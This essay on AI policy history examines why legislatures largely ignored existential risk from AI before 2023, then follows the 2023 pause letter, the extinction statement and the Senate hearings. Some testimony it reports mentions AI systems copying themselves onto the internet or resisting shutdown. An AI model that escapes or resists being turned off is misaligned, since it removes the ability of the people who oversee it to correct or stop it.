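A legislature does not need every member to be an expert. As Obernolte told the Associated Press, members regularly vote on complicated legal, financial and scientific matters, and the rules of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, are not much simpler than computers. Members rely on a few colleagues they trust, on committee staff and on research offices. Kenneth Lowande, a political scientist quoted in The Christian Science Monitor, says lobbyists are also "banging down their door to give them briefings". A legislature may therefore have been able to act even if its average member knew little.

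By 2022, several people in or close to government had relevant expertise. Bill Foster, a physicist, had chaired a House task force on AI in financial services since 2019. Jason Matheny, a former Oxford researcher who served on the National Security Commission on AI, took a White House post on technology and national security in 2021. In Britain, Martin Rees, an astronomer who co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, had sat in the House of Lords since 2005. The officials who wrote the American chip controls understood how companies train large models, and the drafters of the EU Council's text on general-purpose AI knew how developers sell them.

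But expertise in one part of government did not automatically spread to the rest. Foster's task force dealt with finance, and the chip controls came from an export office. Congressional offices also had fewer specialists than the list of names suggests. Goba reports that placing aides who knew about AI in members' offices was still a priority for the AI Caucus in February 2023. House Speaker Kevin McCarthy was planning to have the Massachusetts Institute of Technology give members a crash course in advanced technology.

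### Technology, industry and arguments about risk

The evidence of poor understanding is strongest for the technology itself. Around half of American local officials felt unready to make decisions about AI, and several of the better-informed members of Congress thought their colleagues understood it poorly. This evidence doesn't measure what federal legislators knew, but nothing from the period suggests that ordinary members had a good grasp of machine learning. They could have got a competent explanation from committee staff or a research office within days of asking. That explanation was less likely to cover the scaling laws, or the finding that larger models acquire abilities nobody planned, unless the member knew to ask about them.

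Much less is known about how well legislators and officials understood the industry. Neither the surveys of local officials nor the email experiment covered the companies building frontier models, their spending or what they were trying to build. Some officials certainly knew a good deal, including the Commission staff who had dealt with OpenAI over the AI Act. Beyer's surprise at ChatGPT suggests that even an interested member of Congress had not followed the industry closely, since OpenAI had by then been selling access to GPT-3 for more than two years. But this is only one case, and ChatGPT's success surprised many people who did follow the industry.

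Researchers would have learned more by asking officials a few factual questions in the spring of 2022, such as to name a company that had trained a large language model, to guess what the training cost, or to say what OpenAI had been founded to build. Nobody can run that survey now, because legislators who have spent years reading about ChatGPT cannot reliably report what they knew before its release.

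Nearly everyone knew the story of machines that rise against their makers, and Obernolte's colleagues raised it often enough to frustrate him. Far fewer people had encountered the argument that AI is risky because of misdirected goals and loss of control. They included people behind the White House, EU and British texts that touch on it, and any senator or aide who had looked into the exchanges around the early hearings. No survey shows how many ordinary legislators could have stated the argument in 2022.

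People who knew the argument for existential risk often gave it a low priority. JASON's scientists had dismissed it, and according to *No red lines*, Floridi and Dignum had opposed the passage on long-term risks in the EU's ethics guidelines. Both groups had technical knowledge, so a better-educated Congress or European Parliament might well have heard the argument and still turned to other subjects.

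## Why existential risk stayed off most agendas before 2023

Ignorance only partly explains the neglect of existential risk from AI. Other explanations include short political terms and industry influence. One way to test them is to compare AI with pandemics and asteroid strikes, which can also kill huge numbers of people. Governments had policies on both before 2023, so an explanation that applies equally to asteroids cannot account for the neglect of AI on its own.

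According to *Managing and mitigating future public health risks*, national risk assessments have traditionally overlooked global catastrophic risks. Policies on asteroids and disease outbreaks were exceptions. In July 1994 astronomers watched pieces of a comet crash into Jupiter and leave marks about as wide as the Earth. Four years later NASA, under pressure from Congress, committed to finding 90% of near-Earth objects at least a kilometre across within ten years. In 2005 Congress extended the search to objects as small as 140 metres across. The same year, after the SARS outbreak of 2003, members of the World Health Organization agreed to report any outbreak that might become an international emergency.

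### What officials said about catastrophic risk

For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people in and around government about this question. The interviews took place between late 2019 and 2020 and lasted 30 to 80 minutes each. Some interviewees were civil servants working for the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and the others worked for companies or civil society groups. All dealt with AI or biotechnology, though not always with catastrophic risk. The researchers began with contacts they trusted and found others through them. This gave them access to some very senior people, but probably also favoured those who took the subject seriously.

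Each interview covered the participant's work, the dangers they expected from technology over the next 50 to 100 years, and how well existing arrangements dealt with those dangers. The researchers also asked what prevented better arrangements and what role the public should play. They grouped the answers into four themes: scepticism about existing arrangements, realism about power politics, confidence in what individuals can do, and hope for action outside government.

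The participants generally thought the world was badly prepared. One participant who wrote AI policy did not know what the response would be if AI caused a sudden international crisis. A UN specialist in health security said in early 2020, "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late". Yet several participants preferred not to dwell on threats and quickly turned to problems they could fix by extending their existing work. A leading policy-maker on AI found it hard to talk meaningfully in very general terms.

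Many participants believed that one official could do a lot of good, especially by shaping the vocabulary of a new subject before political positions hardened. One had read theoretical work on AGI and told decision-makers about its dangers. Another had persuaded a senior congressional aide, and together they changed a few words in a directive so that a significant sum went to ethics research. This participant said the aide's boss "doesn't really actually care or understand these issues". But several participants thought the most promising route was outside government, among scientists, companies and investors. New public institutions, such as a commissioner for future generations, did not come up naturally in the interviews.

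Nathan and Hyams concluded that governments neglect catastrophic risks partly by accident, because people in government have too little time and no agreed vocabulary for them, and partly because states compete with one another. They interviewed 16 officials, staff and outsiders, but no elected politicians, and do not claim that the sample represents all policy-makers. Covid-19 broke out partway through the interviews.

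### No disaster, no yardstick and no draft law

In Kingdon's account, politicians can act on a subject only once it has a recognised problem and a workable proposal. By 2022 AI had caused wrongful arrests and fatal car crashes, but no accident had shown the public on a small scale what losing control of it could mean. The public had received that kind of warning about asteroids in February 2013, when a rock about 20 metres wide exploded near the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured around 1,500 people.

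A senior government adviser told Nathan and Hyams in late 2019 that the United States had rethought its security only after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that the same would happen with pandemics: "Something's going to happen, and then it's going to be obvious". Covid-19 proved the adviser right within months and made catastrophe in general a more respectable subject. *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)* quotes Guterres's 2021 proposals for the UN, in which he urges institutions to prepare for "potentially more extreme, or even existential, threats". This interest drew a little more attention to AI, but nobody could point to an AI disaster.

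No one could measure the existential risk from AI, either. Astronomers can estimate what share of the large asteroids they have found, and health agencies can count infections. Training compute was measurable and growing fast, but experts had not agreed how much of it made a model dangerous, and their estimates of the chance of extinction were opinions. Even the general category of existential risk was new to official bodies. The UN's disaster-reduction office (UNDRR) and the International Science Council, a worldwide federation of scientific organisations, published their briefing note on hazards with catastrophic or existential potential only in 2023.

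Legislators also had no draft bill to work from. In 2016 the people most worried about AGI asked the White House for research grants, which require funding but no new law. In April 2020 a large group of researchers led by Miles Brundage of OpenAI proposed outside audits, shared records of AI accidents and better measurement of compute. But they were writing for developers and funders as much as for governments, and hardly anyone had turned such ideas into legal text. Asteroid risk is easier to legislate on, because a legislature can tell an agency to find 90% of the asteroids above a certain size and check its progress ten years later.

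The European Union drafted a comprehensive AI law without a disaster to prompt it, because it could start from its product-safety rules. The lack of a policy proposal may therefore have done more than the lack of a disaster to keep existential risk off legislative agendas.

### Short terms and crowded diaries

Elections come every few years, but in 2016 most experts thought general AI was decades away. A politician who spends money on preventing a distant danger bears the cost now and gets little credit later, because nobody notices a catastrophe that doesn't happen. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge argues in a policy brief that political systems often give leaders too little reason to think about long-term issues, especially when those issues involve vested interests and hard trade-offs.

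The officials in Nathan and Hyams's study recognised this problem in public agencies as well as among politicians. One with long UN experience said that staff of international bodies respond to the 24-hour news cycle, rival agencies competing for budgets and instructions from member states. An epidemiologist who had advised governments said public health agencies struggle to get lasting funding. A former government researcher was more forgiving, comparing lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs" who have no time to think beyond the next thing.

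Elections do not seem to have been the main obstacle, because unelected bodies did not give existential risk much more attention than elected ones did. Most members of the House of Lords sit for life, yet a Lords committee set superintelligence aside in 2018. China's leaders do not face competitive elections and had planned their AI policy as far ahead as 2030, but Chinese officials and their advisers mentioned AGI only in texts without legal force. Elected politicians can also legislate for the distant future once they accept that a danger is real. In 2019 the British Parliament made it a legal duty to cut the country's net greenhouse gas emissions to zero by 2050. Short horizons may have lowered the priority of AI risk, but they do not explain why it ranked so far below climate change.

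### One country pays and the whole world benefits

Safety from extinction is a global public good. Nobody can be excluded from it, and one country's benefit does not reduce another's. Future of Humanity Institute (2017) described existential risks as "typically transnational and intergenerational", so most of the people who gain from a safety measure live abroad or have not been born. A government that considers only the benefits to its own living citizens will do too little, and it has a reason to wait for others to act.

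Take a country of 80 million people in a world of 8 billion, or 1% of the total. Suppose it can adopt a measure that costs it $100 billion and lowers the chance of human extinction by one in 10,000. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic works the same way with others:

expected lives saved worldwide = 8 billion ÷ 10,000 = 800,000

expected lives saved at home = 80 million ÷ 10,000 = 8,000

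The measure costs $125,000 per life if the government counts everyone, and $12.5 million per life if it counts only its own citizens. A government that counts only its own citizens and will spend up to $10 million to save a life, roughly the figure American agencies use, will reject the measure, although by the same standard its benefit to the world is 80 times its cost. A country with 1% of the world's people will pay for safety on its own only if the global benefit is more than 100 times the cost.

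The United States, however, has about 4% of the world's population. On the same figures, the measure would save about 33,000 American lives, worth about $330 billion, so the US government should have been willing to pay the full cost itself. China, with nearly 18% of the world's population, had an even stronger reason to do so. Most of the leading laboratories were in these two countries, where the public-good argument is weakest.

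It is also weak for cheap measures. At a cost of $50 million to the smaller country, a rule requiring companies to report their largest training runs would have been worthwhile if it saved five of that country's citizens. To do that, it would only have had to lower the chance of extinction by one in 16 million.

The example leaves out several things that favour action. Countries can share costs by treaty, voters may care about foreigners and their own descendants, and safety rules may prevent smaller accidents at home.

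It also leaves out reasons to hold back. A country without a frontier developer may be unable to lower the risk however much it spends. A country that has one may lose business or military advantage to rivals if it acts, and its action might save nobody if those rivals then build the same systems with less care. In Nathan and Hyams's study, the UN health specialist said that when a country produces something in a crisis, its politicians' first obligation is to their own citizens. The director of a non-governmental organisation said that regulation in one place "might just encourage those businesses to go elsewhere".

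The history of asteroid policy suggests that a rich country will sometimes provide a global public good by itself if the cost is low. American surveys have discovered the great majority of known near-Earth asteroids, and everyone benefits.

### A danger without a ministry

Budgets and bills usually come from the department responsible for a subject. NASA has had a planetary defence office since 2016, and Global Challenges Foundation (2023) lists the office's head, Lindley Johnson, as a contributor with the title Planetary Defense Officer. Health ministries deal with pandemics. Some officials were responsible for AI, but they worked mostly on growth, product rules, technical standards or exports. Nobody in Washington was responsible for extinction risk in general until December 2022, when Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security the task of assessing catastrophic threats.

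When no one in government is responsible for a subject, it tends to appear in one report and be dropped from later ones. Britain's 2021 AI strategy discussed AGI, for example, but the next year's progress report did not. The White House's 2016 plan to watch for AI milestones did not bind the next administration.

*Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers* (Boyd and Wilson, 2020) examined how documents in the United Nations digital library discuss existential risks. Of 97 mentions, 67 (69%) concerned nuclear war. That left 30 for all other topics, including AI, synthetic biology, supervolcanoes and existential risk as a category. Nuclear weapons had treaties, an inspection agency and permanent forums where diplomats discussed them.

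Boyd and Wilson took the result as a sign that the other threats got too little attention, and wanted UN members to treat AI much as they already treated nuclear war and near-Earth objects. Counting mentions is a rough measure of policy, though, because diplomats can support action on a threat without calling it an existential risk. In 2013, for example, the General Assembly welcomed plans for an international asteroid warning network. National governments were not far ahead of the UN. Boyd and Wilson later described RAND's 2024 report as the first comprehensive assessment of such risks that the US government had mandated.

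The lack of a responsible office both causes neglect and partly results from it. NASA, for example, had searched systematically for large asteroids for almost two decades before it set up its planetary defence office.

### The science fiction problem

Many politicians knew the idea of AI turning on humanity mainly from films, and a politician who raised it risked looking foolish. One participant in Nathan and Hyams's study said that talk of global catastrophic risk "scares" senior leaders and strikes officials as "too far out", and preferred the phrase "tail end risk mitigation". Another hoped that within three to five years people could mention such work to a four-star general without seeming like "a doomsday prepper". Several thought it helped when respected figures gave speeches or wrote articles about AI, as Henry Kissinger did in a 2018 essay in *The Atlantic*.

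Most of the AI experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought the dominant stories about AI came from science fiction rather than from the state of the technology. One said that Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark had written wonderful stories that made superintelligence "a very easy thing to talk about", but that this did not mean it was the greatest risk.

Still, fiction has sometimes put a danger on the agenda. In June 1983 President Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and almost starts a nuclear war. He asked his top general whether something like it could happen, and the general told him the problem was much worse than he thought. In 1984 Reagan signed a directive on computer security. In 1998, the year NASA took on its asteroid search, Hollywood released two films about objects from space threatening the Earth,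 and the films evidently did not discredit the search. Reagan's general and NASA's astronomers could vouch for the real dangers behind the stories. JASON's scientists, by contrast, had dismissed claims of an existential threat from AI.

### Innovation, China and present harms

Existential risk also competed with other ways of talking about AI. Schiff had already found that innovation was by far the most common frame in 63 federal documents. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) then compared tweets by members of Congress from 2017 to 2019 with about 4.9 million public tweets that carried the hashtag #AI and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. He used keyword lists to sort the material into three frames that could overlap: innovation, ethics and international competition.

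Members of Congress rarely tweeted about AI of any kind. From 2017 through 2019, 612 members posted about 1.1 million tweets, of which 1,477, or about one in 750, concerned AI. Fewer than half of those members mentioned it. Of the AI tweets, 417 fitted the innovation frame, 413 the ethics frame and 187 the competition frame. The ethics frame's share of AI tweets rose from almost zero in early 2017 to about half by the end of 2019, while the competition frame's share rose from almost zero to about a quarter.

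Schiff also tested whether the public's interest in AI predicted Congress's. In a week when the public tweeted about AI one standard deviation more than usual, members of Congress tweeted about it 22% more than their average. The link was about as strong for innovation, at 20%, but was not statistically significant for ethics or competition. Schiff warns that this does not prove causation, since other events could have moved both groups. People who use the hashtag #AI are also not typical voters. If the pattern is real, Congress was most responsive to the public on the economic side of AI, and public worry about extinction would probably not have moved it much.

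Schiff did not measure that worry separately. His keywords for ethics include "humanity", "threat", "fear" and "human control", so he would have counted a tweet about machines wiping out humanity in the same category as one about biased hiring software. A 2017 Department of Homeland Security study of AI narratives did separate it, with a category called "Threat to Humanity".

Ethics grew to feature in half of the AI tweets within three years, which suggests that talk of innovation did not shut out new concerns. But present harms, unlike extinction, had identifiable victims and established groups that spoke up for them.

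More recent evidence points the same way. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. They argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp, whereas harms such as job losses and damage to mental health raise concern. They work for organisations that want to mobilise the public. Their study is also only indirect evidence about legislators before 2023, because it tested ordinary people after the debate had become familiar.

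### Industry influence

Technology companies had money, expertise and easy access to governments, and some had reason to fear costly rules. They influenced AI policy. Industry representatives got the term "red lines" removed from the EU's ethics guidelines, and OpenAI lobbied against parts of the draft AI Act. But those disputes were about prohibited uses and duties for general-purpose systems. Hardly anyone had proposed a law on the risk of human extinction from AI for the companies to oppose. Schiff mentions that industry might have captured AI policy after the years he studied, but he did not test this.

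Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, describe the opposite accusation, common among critics, that talk of extinction helps technology companies by drawing attention away from the harm their products already do. Companies do not seem to have pursued this strategy much before 2023. OpenAI's co-founder did not mention extinction in his 2016 testimony to the Senate, and the company's 2022 paper on the AI Act discussed deepfakes and hiring. Companies and governments both wanted growth, and this shared interest may have kept extinction off the agenda without any lobbying on the subject.

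### Few advocates, and cautious ones

In a foresight paper, the Government of Canada (2023) credited "a handful of influential thinkers and organizations" with making existential risk a prominent category. In 2022 the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which considered AI one of the most pressing problems in the world, estimated that only about 400 people worldwide worked directly on preventing an AI-related existential catastrophe. Around three-quarters of them did technical research, which left perhaps 100 for strategy, policy and advocacy.

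Official texts that mention existential risk, such as California's resolution and the British AI strategy, often trace back to a few advocates, so more advocates might have got the idea into a bill.

Some people who worried about existential risk also held back from raising it with policy-makers. They feared that a clumsy law might do harm, that the subject might become partisan, or that governments that heard how powerful AI could become would race to build it. Katja Grace, who had run the surveys of AI researchers, wrote in her December 2022 essay "Let's think about slowing down AI" that people worried about extinction seemed to have mostly dismissed or ignored the idea of deliberately slowing AI.

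Others went to Washington but worked on subjects that officials already cared about. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, gave $55 million to start a research centre on security and emerging technology at Georgetown University, with Jason Matheny as its first director. The centre became known for work on chips, skilled workers and Chinese AI.

This sort of caution is hard to measure afterwards, because an adviser who fears extinction but writes about semiconductor supply chains leaves much the same record as one who cares only about semiconductors.

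### Was the neglect justified?

Perhaps existential risk deserved little of a legislature's time. No one had built an AGI, the argument that one could cause extinction had several disputed steps, and the experts a legislator might consult disagreed. Present harms had a stronger claim on legislators' attention. A man wrongly arrested because of faulty face recognition can testify to a committee. A court can establish what went wrong, and a legislature can restrict the software and see whether such arrests become rarer. Nobody in 2019 could have shown that a particular law would make extinction less likely.

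*Democratising Risk* criticises an influential "techno-utopian" approach to existential risk for failing to represent what most people want and for hiding moral assumptions behind abstract definitions. It also warns that studying existential risk could make other catastrophes more likely. On this view, a legislature that adopted the field's priorities would be deferring to a small and unusual group.

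People who take the risk seriously reply that an unlikely danger can still deserve attention. A legislator in 2019 who thought the AI researchers' median estimate of 5% was fifty times too high would still have put the risk at one in 1,000. With almost 8 billion people alive, that implied an expected loss of nearly 8 million lives. Sceptics can answer that this reasoning would put any story that was terrible enough ahead of every real problem, and that multiplying an uncheckable probability by the world's population does not make it reliable. That is a good reason not to spend heavily on the risk, though it hardly counts against spending a little to learn more about it.

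Saying that present harms came first also gives Congress too much credit. By the end of 2022 it had not passed a general law on biased algorithms or face recognition either, and members who gave no time to extinction risk had not turned to harms such as wrongful arrests instead.

Legislatures' neglect is easiest to justify for detailed rules on AGI in the mid-2010s, when nobody could say which systems the rules should cover. It is much harder to justify by 2021, when researchers had published the scaling laws, GPT-3 was on sale, and only a few companies could afford the largest training runs. No legislature before 2023 enacted a duty to report those runs, though it would have cost little and been useful even to officials who worried about fraud or bias and thought the idea of extinction absurd.

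### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

This dispute became much more intense after ChatGPT's release. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A week later, a *Washington Post* article called existential risk from AI "purely hypothetical".

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Each participant read five headlines with opening lines about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group that read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Depending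 on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how large their impact would be.

Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they slightly increased it. The best evidence that they distract from immediate harms came from the second experiment, in which people who had read them rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment. Participants in the third experiment thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones,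 whichever headlines they had read.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats Hoes and Gilardi's experiments as refuting the claim that existential risk distracts from immediate harms. That is fair for the public's attitudes, since people answering a survey can worry more about one harm without worrying less about another. But the experiments did not test legislators, and a committee that spends a morning on loss of control cannot spend the same morning on hiring software. The experiments do not settle whether discussing extinction takes time from other subjects in a legislature. Before 2023, legislatures spent too little time on extinction for this to matter much.

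### Which explanations have the best support

The explanation with the most direct evidence is that officials and their advisers thought the danger remote, speculative or less pressing than other risks. The White House, JASON and the House of Lords committee all said so in writing. The order of the remaining explanations is a judgement, because several causes overlap and nobody has measured their separate effects.

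| Explanation, from best to least supported | Strength of the evidence | Would it also predict neglect of pandemics or asteroids? |
|---|---|---|
| Officials thought the danger remote or speculative | Strong; they gave this reason themselves | No for pandemics; partly for asteroids, which are a remote danger but a measurable one |
| No disaster, indicator or draft law | Strong for the indicator and the law, weaker for the disaster | No; both had warning events, measurements and practical remedies |
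| No responsible ministry | Fairly strong, but partly an effect of neglect | No for pandemics; at first for asteroids |
| Competition from other frames | Strong that they dominated, weak that they displaced existential risk | No |
| Few and cautious advocates | Moderate; caution leaves little trace | Yes for asteroids, which a small group of astronomers championed |
| Short electoral horizons | Moderate; officials describe them, but unelected bodies did little better | Yes, both |
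| Association with science fiction | Limited; a few officials' accounts, with counterexamples | Yes, especially asteroids |
| Safety as a global public good | Sound in theory, weak for large countries and cheap measures | Yes, both |
| Industry influence | Weak on this subject before 2023 | No |

Short political horizons, associations with science fiction and the public-good problem may still have mattered, even though they would also lead one to expect neglect of asteroids and pandemics. They probably made it harder to win support for preventing any catastrophe, which would help explain why even public health agencies struggled to get lasting funding. AI risk also faced doubts from experts, and it had no standard measure and no dedicated government office.

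The estimated size of a danger seems to have counted for much less. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in a million from an asteroid or comet and one in ten from AI. Even if his figure for AI were a thousand times too high, the risk from AI would still be a hundred times greater. Similarly, the World Academy of Art and Science notes in its summary of a Global Challenges Foundation report from December 2025 that countries coordinate their response to asteroids but have nothing comparable for tipping points in the Earth's natural systems, which pose a higher risk.

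## 2023: legislators hear the extinction warning

After ChatGPT was released, politicians could try a language model themselves, and for several months they talked mainly about its everyday effects. Fortune (2023) described how teachers' panic over homework had grown into wider concern about falsehoods, copyright and lost jobs. Warnings of human extinction reached most legislators only in the spring of 2023, through two public statements. By the end of the year, Britain's prime minister, the president of the European Commission and an influential American senator had all spoken publicly about extinction or loss of control, but none of their legislatures had passed a law on either.

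### A letter and a sentence

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March from the charity Future of Life Institute, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The institute asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization". It recommended that policy-makers introduce dedicated regulators, tracking of the most capable systems and of large stocks of computing power, audits, liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

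By 29 March more than 1,100 people had signed the letter, according to Fortune (2023), including Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, also signed, as his Montreal institute, Mila, announced in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. Pranksters added some false names to the early list. Many readers took the letter for an attack on all AI research, so within days the Future of Life Institute published *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which explained that the letter asked for a pause only in training models larger than GPT-4.

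No government imposed a pause. On 30 March a reporter at the White House read out a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI that without an indefinite halt "literally everyone on Earth will die". People in the room laughed, and the press secretary remarked on the reporter's delivery. Italy's data protection authority stopped ChatGPT for about a month, but its reasons were privacy and the lack of age checks. The most considered reply came in April from twelve members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act. They rejected some of the letter's more alarmist statements, agreed that powerful AI needed much more political attention, and asked the European and American presidents to call a world summit.

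On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research charity in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed it, including Bengio and his fellow pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google so that he could speak freely. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, as did Congressman Ted Lieu. The statement did not commit anyone to a policy, so it was much easier for a company to sign than the call for a pause.

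Rishi Sunak, Britain's prime minister, had met the three company heads six days earlier, and the official account listed "existential threats" among the risks discussed. After the statement he said the government was looking at the matter very carefully.

### The Senate hearing of 16 May

The best evidence of how American legislators understood the subject that spring is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the official transcript of a subcommittee hearing held between the letter and the statement. Thirteen senators questioned Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor known for his criticism of language models. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, began by playing a recording of a software clone of his voice reading words written by ChatGPT.

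Blumenthal then reminded Altman that he had called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal added, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs", which he said was his own biggest nightmare. Altman had not been writing about jobs. The line comes from a 2015 blog post, where he went on to explain that such a machine need not be evil to "kill us all". Perhaps Blumenthal's staff had given him the sentence without the rest of the post, or perhaps he found its plain meaning too strange to put to a witness.

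Altman, who had written the sentence, did not correct Blumenthal's misreading of it. He said he was optimistic about jobs. Marcus told the senators that employment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never said what was. When pressed again, Altman said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that this could happen in many ways. Two weeks later he signed a statement about extinction.

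John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, raised the danger more directly. He asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI, that this might not stop them from regulating it badly, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use it, on purpose or by accident, to "kill all of us". He then asked what two or three rules they would make. Montgomery wanted disclosure and a legal definition of the riskiest uses. Marcus proposed a safety review before wide release like the one for new medicines, an agency able to recall products, and money for safety research.

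In reply to a question Kennedy had asked half in jest, Altman suggested an agency to license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities", along with outside audits and tests that a model must pass before release. One test would check whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet. This was the most specific proposal on loss of control that anyone made that day.

Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked how a law could define the systems it covered. Altman replied that the easiest way was to set a threshold for training compute, which would have to change as methods improved. He said he would prefer to set thresholds for capabilities, such as whether a model could manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. He told another senator that licences were meant for models approaching AGI and that existing models did not need them.

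Senators liked the idea of an agency but agreed less on its purpose. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared AI to nuclear power stations, which need a licence, and was baffled when Montgomery said that IBM saw no need for a new regulator. Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, thought that companies usually capture the agencies that supervise them, and preferred to let injured people sue. Blumenthal warned that companies would "run circles around" an agency that lacked scientific expertise.

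No one defended the pause. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, said, "Nobody's pausing." Marcus had signed the letter but said he took it "spiritually, not literally". Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months, and he thought safety standards mattered more than a fixed waiting period.

The senators repeatedly compared AI with social media, which they believed Congress had regulated far too late. The comparison gave them a strong reason to act early, and it also drew their attention to the harms they knew from social media, such as false election information, damage to children and loss of privacy. Near the end, Marcus pointed out that they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk". Shortly afterwards, Hawley summed up the dangers, listing job losses, loss of privacy, manipulation of behaviour, manipulation of opinion and the decline of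 free elections.

### Ten weeks later

The subcommittee met again on 25 July to hear Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), the published record of the hearing, Blumenthal calls for an agency that would develop countermeasures in advance, for example against an AI system that resists any attempt to turn it off. He mentions extinction by name, and says that the idea of an out-of-control machine is what holds people's attention when he talks to them about AI. He still counts lost jobs among his worst nightmares, but no longer confuses them with extinction.

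Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, said he was researching how people can keep power for ever over machines that will eventually be more powerful than they are. Bengio told the senators that human-level AI, which researchers had thought decades or even centuries away, might now come within a few years or decades, and that five years would be too short to prepare. Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, added that Hinton and Yann LeCun had also revised their estimates. In 2016 the White House had set the issue aside because experts thought general AI was at least decades away. Bengio, one of the most eminent of those experts, was no longer giving that assurance.

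Amodei divided the risks into short, medium and long term, and put the possible threat to humanity in the last group. He spent most of his time on the medium-term risks. Anthropic and a team of biosecurity specialists had studied for six months whether AI could help people make biological weapons. They found that the models of the day could supply some of the missing steps, though unreliably, and Amodei thought that models two or three years later might supply them all. The senators could not check these claims, because they rested on one company's study and an extrapolation from it. But unlike extinction, this danger had an estimated date and a government department responsible for it.

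Accounts of the July 25 Senate Judiciary hearing emphasized very different things. The Center for AI Policy praised its "substantive discussion of existential risks", the subject the group existed to promote, in *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023). Senator Richard Blumenthal's office put election security first in *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*. Senator Josh Hawley's office mentioned supply chains, the movement of AI jobs abroad and Big Tech's role in smaller AI firms in *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Both offices were writing for voters, and neither led with extinction.

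### Closed forums and 181 bills

The law firm Crowell & Moring counted July's hearing as already the Judiciary Committee's fifth on AI that year in *The Future is Here* (2023). Miller (2023) noted in *Transcript* that two Senate subcommittees, including Blumenthal's, held AI hearings on 12 September. The next day, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, opened a series of private "AI Insight Forums".

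Schumer held nine forums between September and December. At the first, which was closed to the press and public, more than sixty senators listened to Musk, Altman, Bill Gates, Mark Zuckerberg and others. Schumer asked whether government should have a role in AI, and everyone raised a hand. Hawley called the forum a "giant cocktail party for big tech". Most of the later forums dealt with subjects such as innovation, jobs, elections and copyright. The eighth, on 6 December, was titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Bengio and Russell attended, as did the chief executive of MIRI, which had sent the White House a written comment in 2016. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher who thinks the fear of extinction is baseless, also attended.

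That afternoon, a House subcommittee discussed the Biden administration's AI policy. The House Oversight Committee's *White House Policy on AI* (2024), the official record, shows the chairwoman, Nancy Mace of South Carolina, listing cyber-attacks, threats to privacy, child abuse images, biased algorithms and weapons made with biotechnology. She thought all of them would look tame if America fell behind China. Neither she nor the senior Democrat mentioned loss of control in their opening statements.

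Members of Congress introduced 181 bills on AI in 2023, up from 88 in 2022, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024*. Worldwide, Stanford counted 2,175 mentions of AI in legislative proceedings, up from 1,247. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many of these bills or mentions concerned catastrophic risk. At least three of the bills clearly did. One would have stopped AI from launching nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, and two dealt with AI and biological threats. If those were the only ones, they made up less than 2% of the total, though a looser definition of catastrophic risk would include some cybersecurity bills.

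None of the three bills would have placed duties on the companies training frontier models. The bill Blumenthal and Hawley introduced in June would have denied AI companies the legal immunity that protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post. In September they proposed a licence for developers of models such as GPT-4, but they published it only as an outline, not as a bill.

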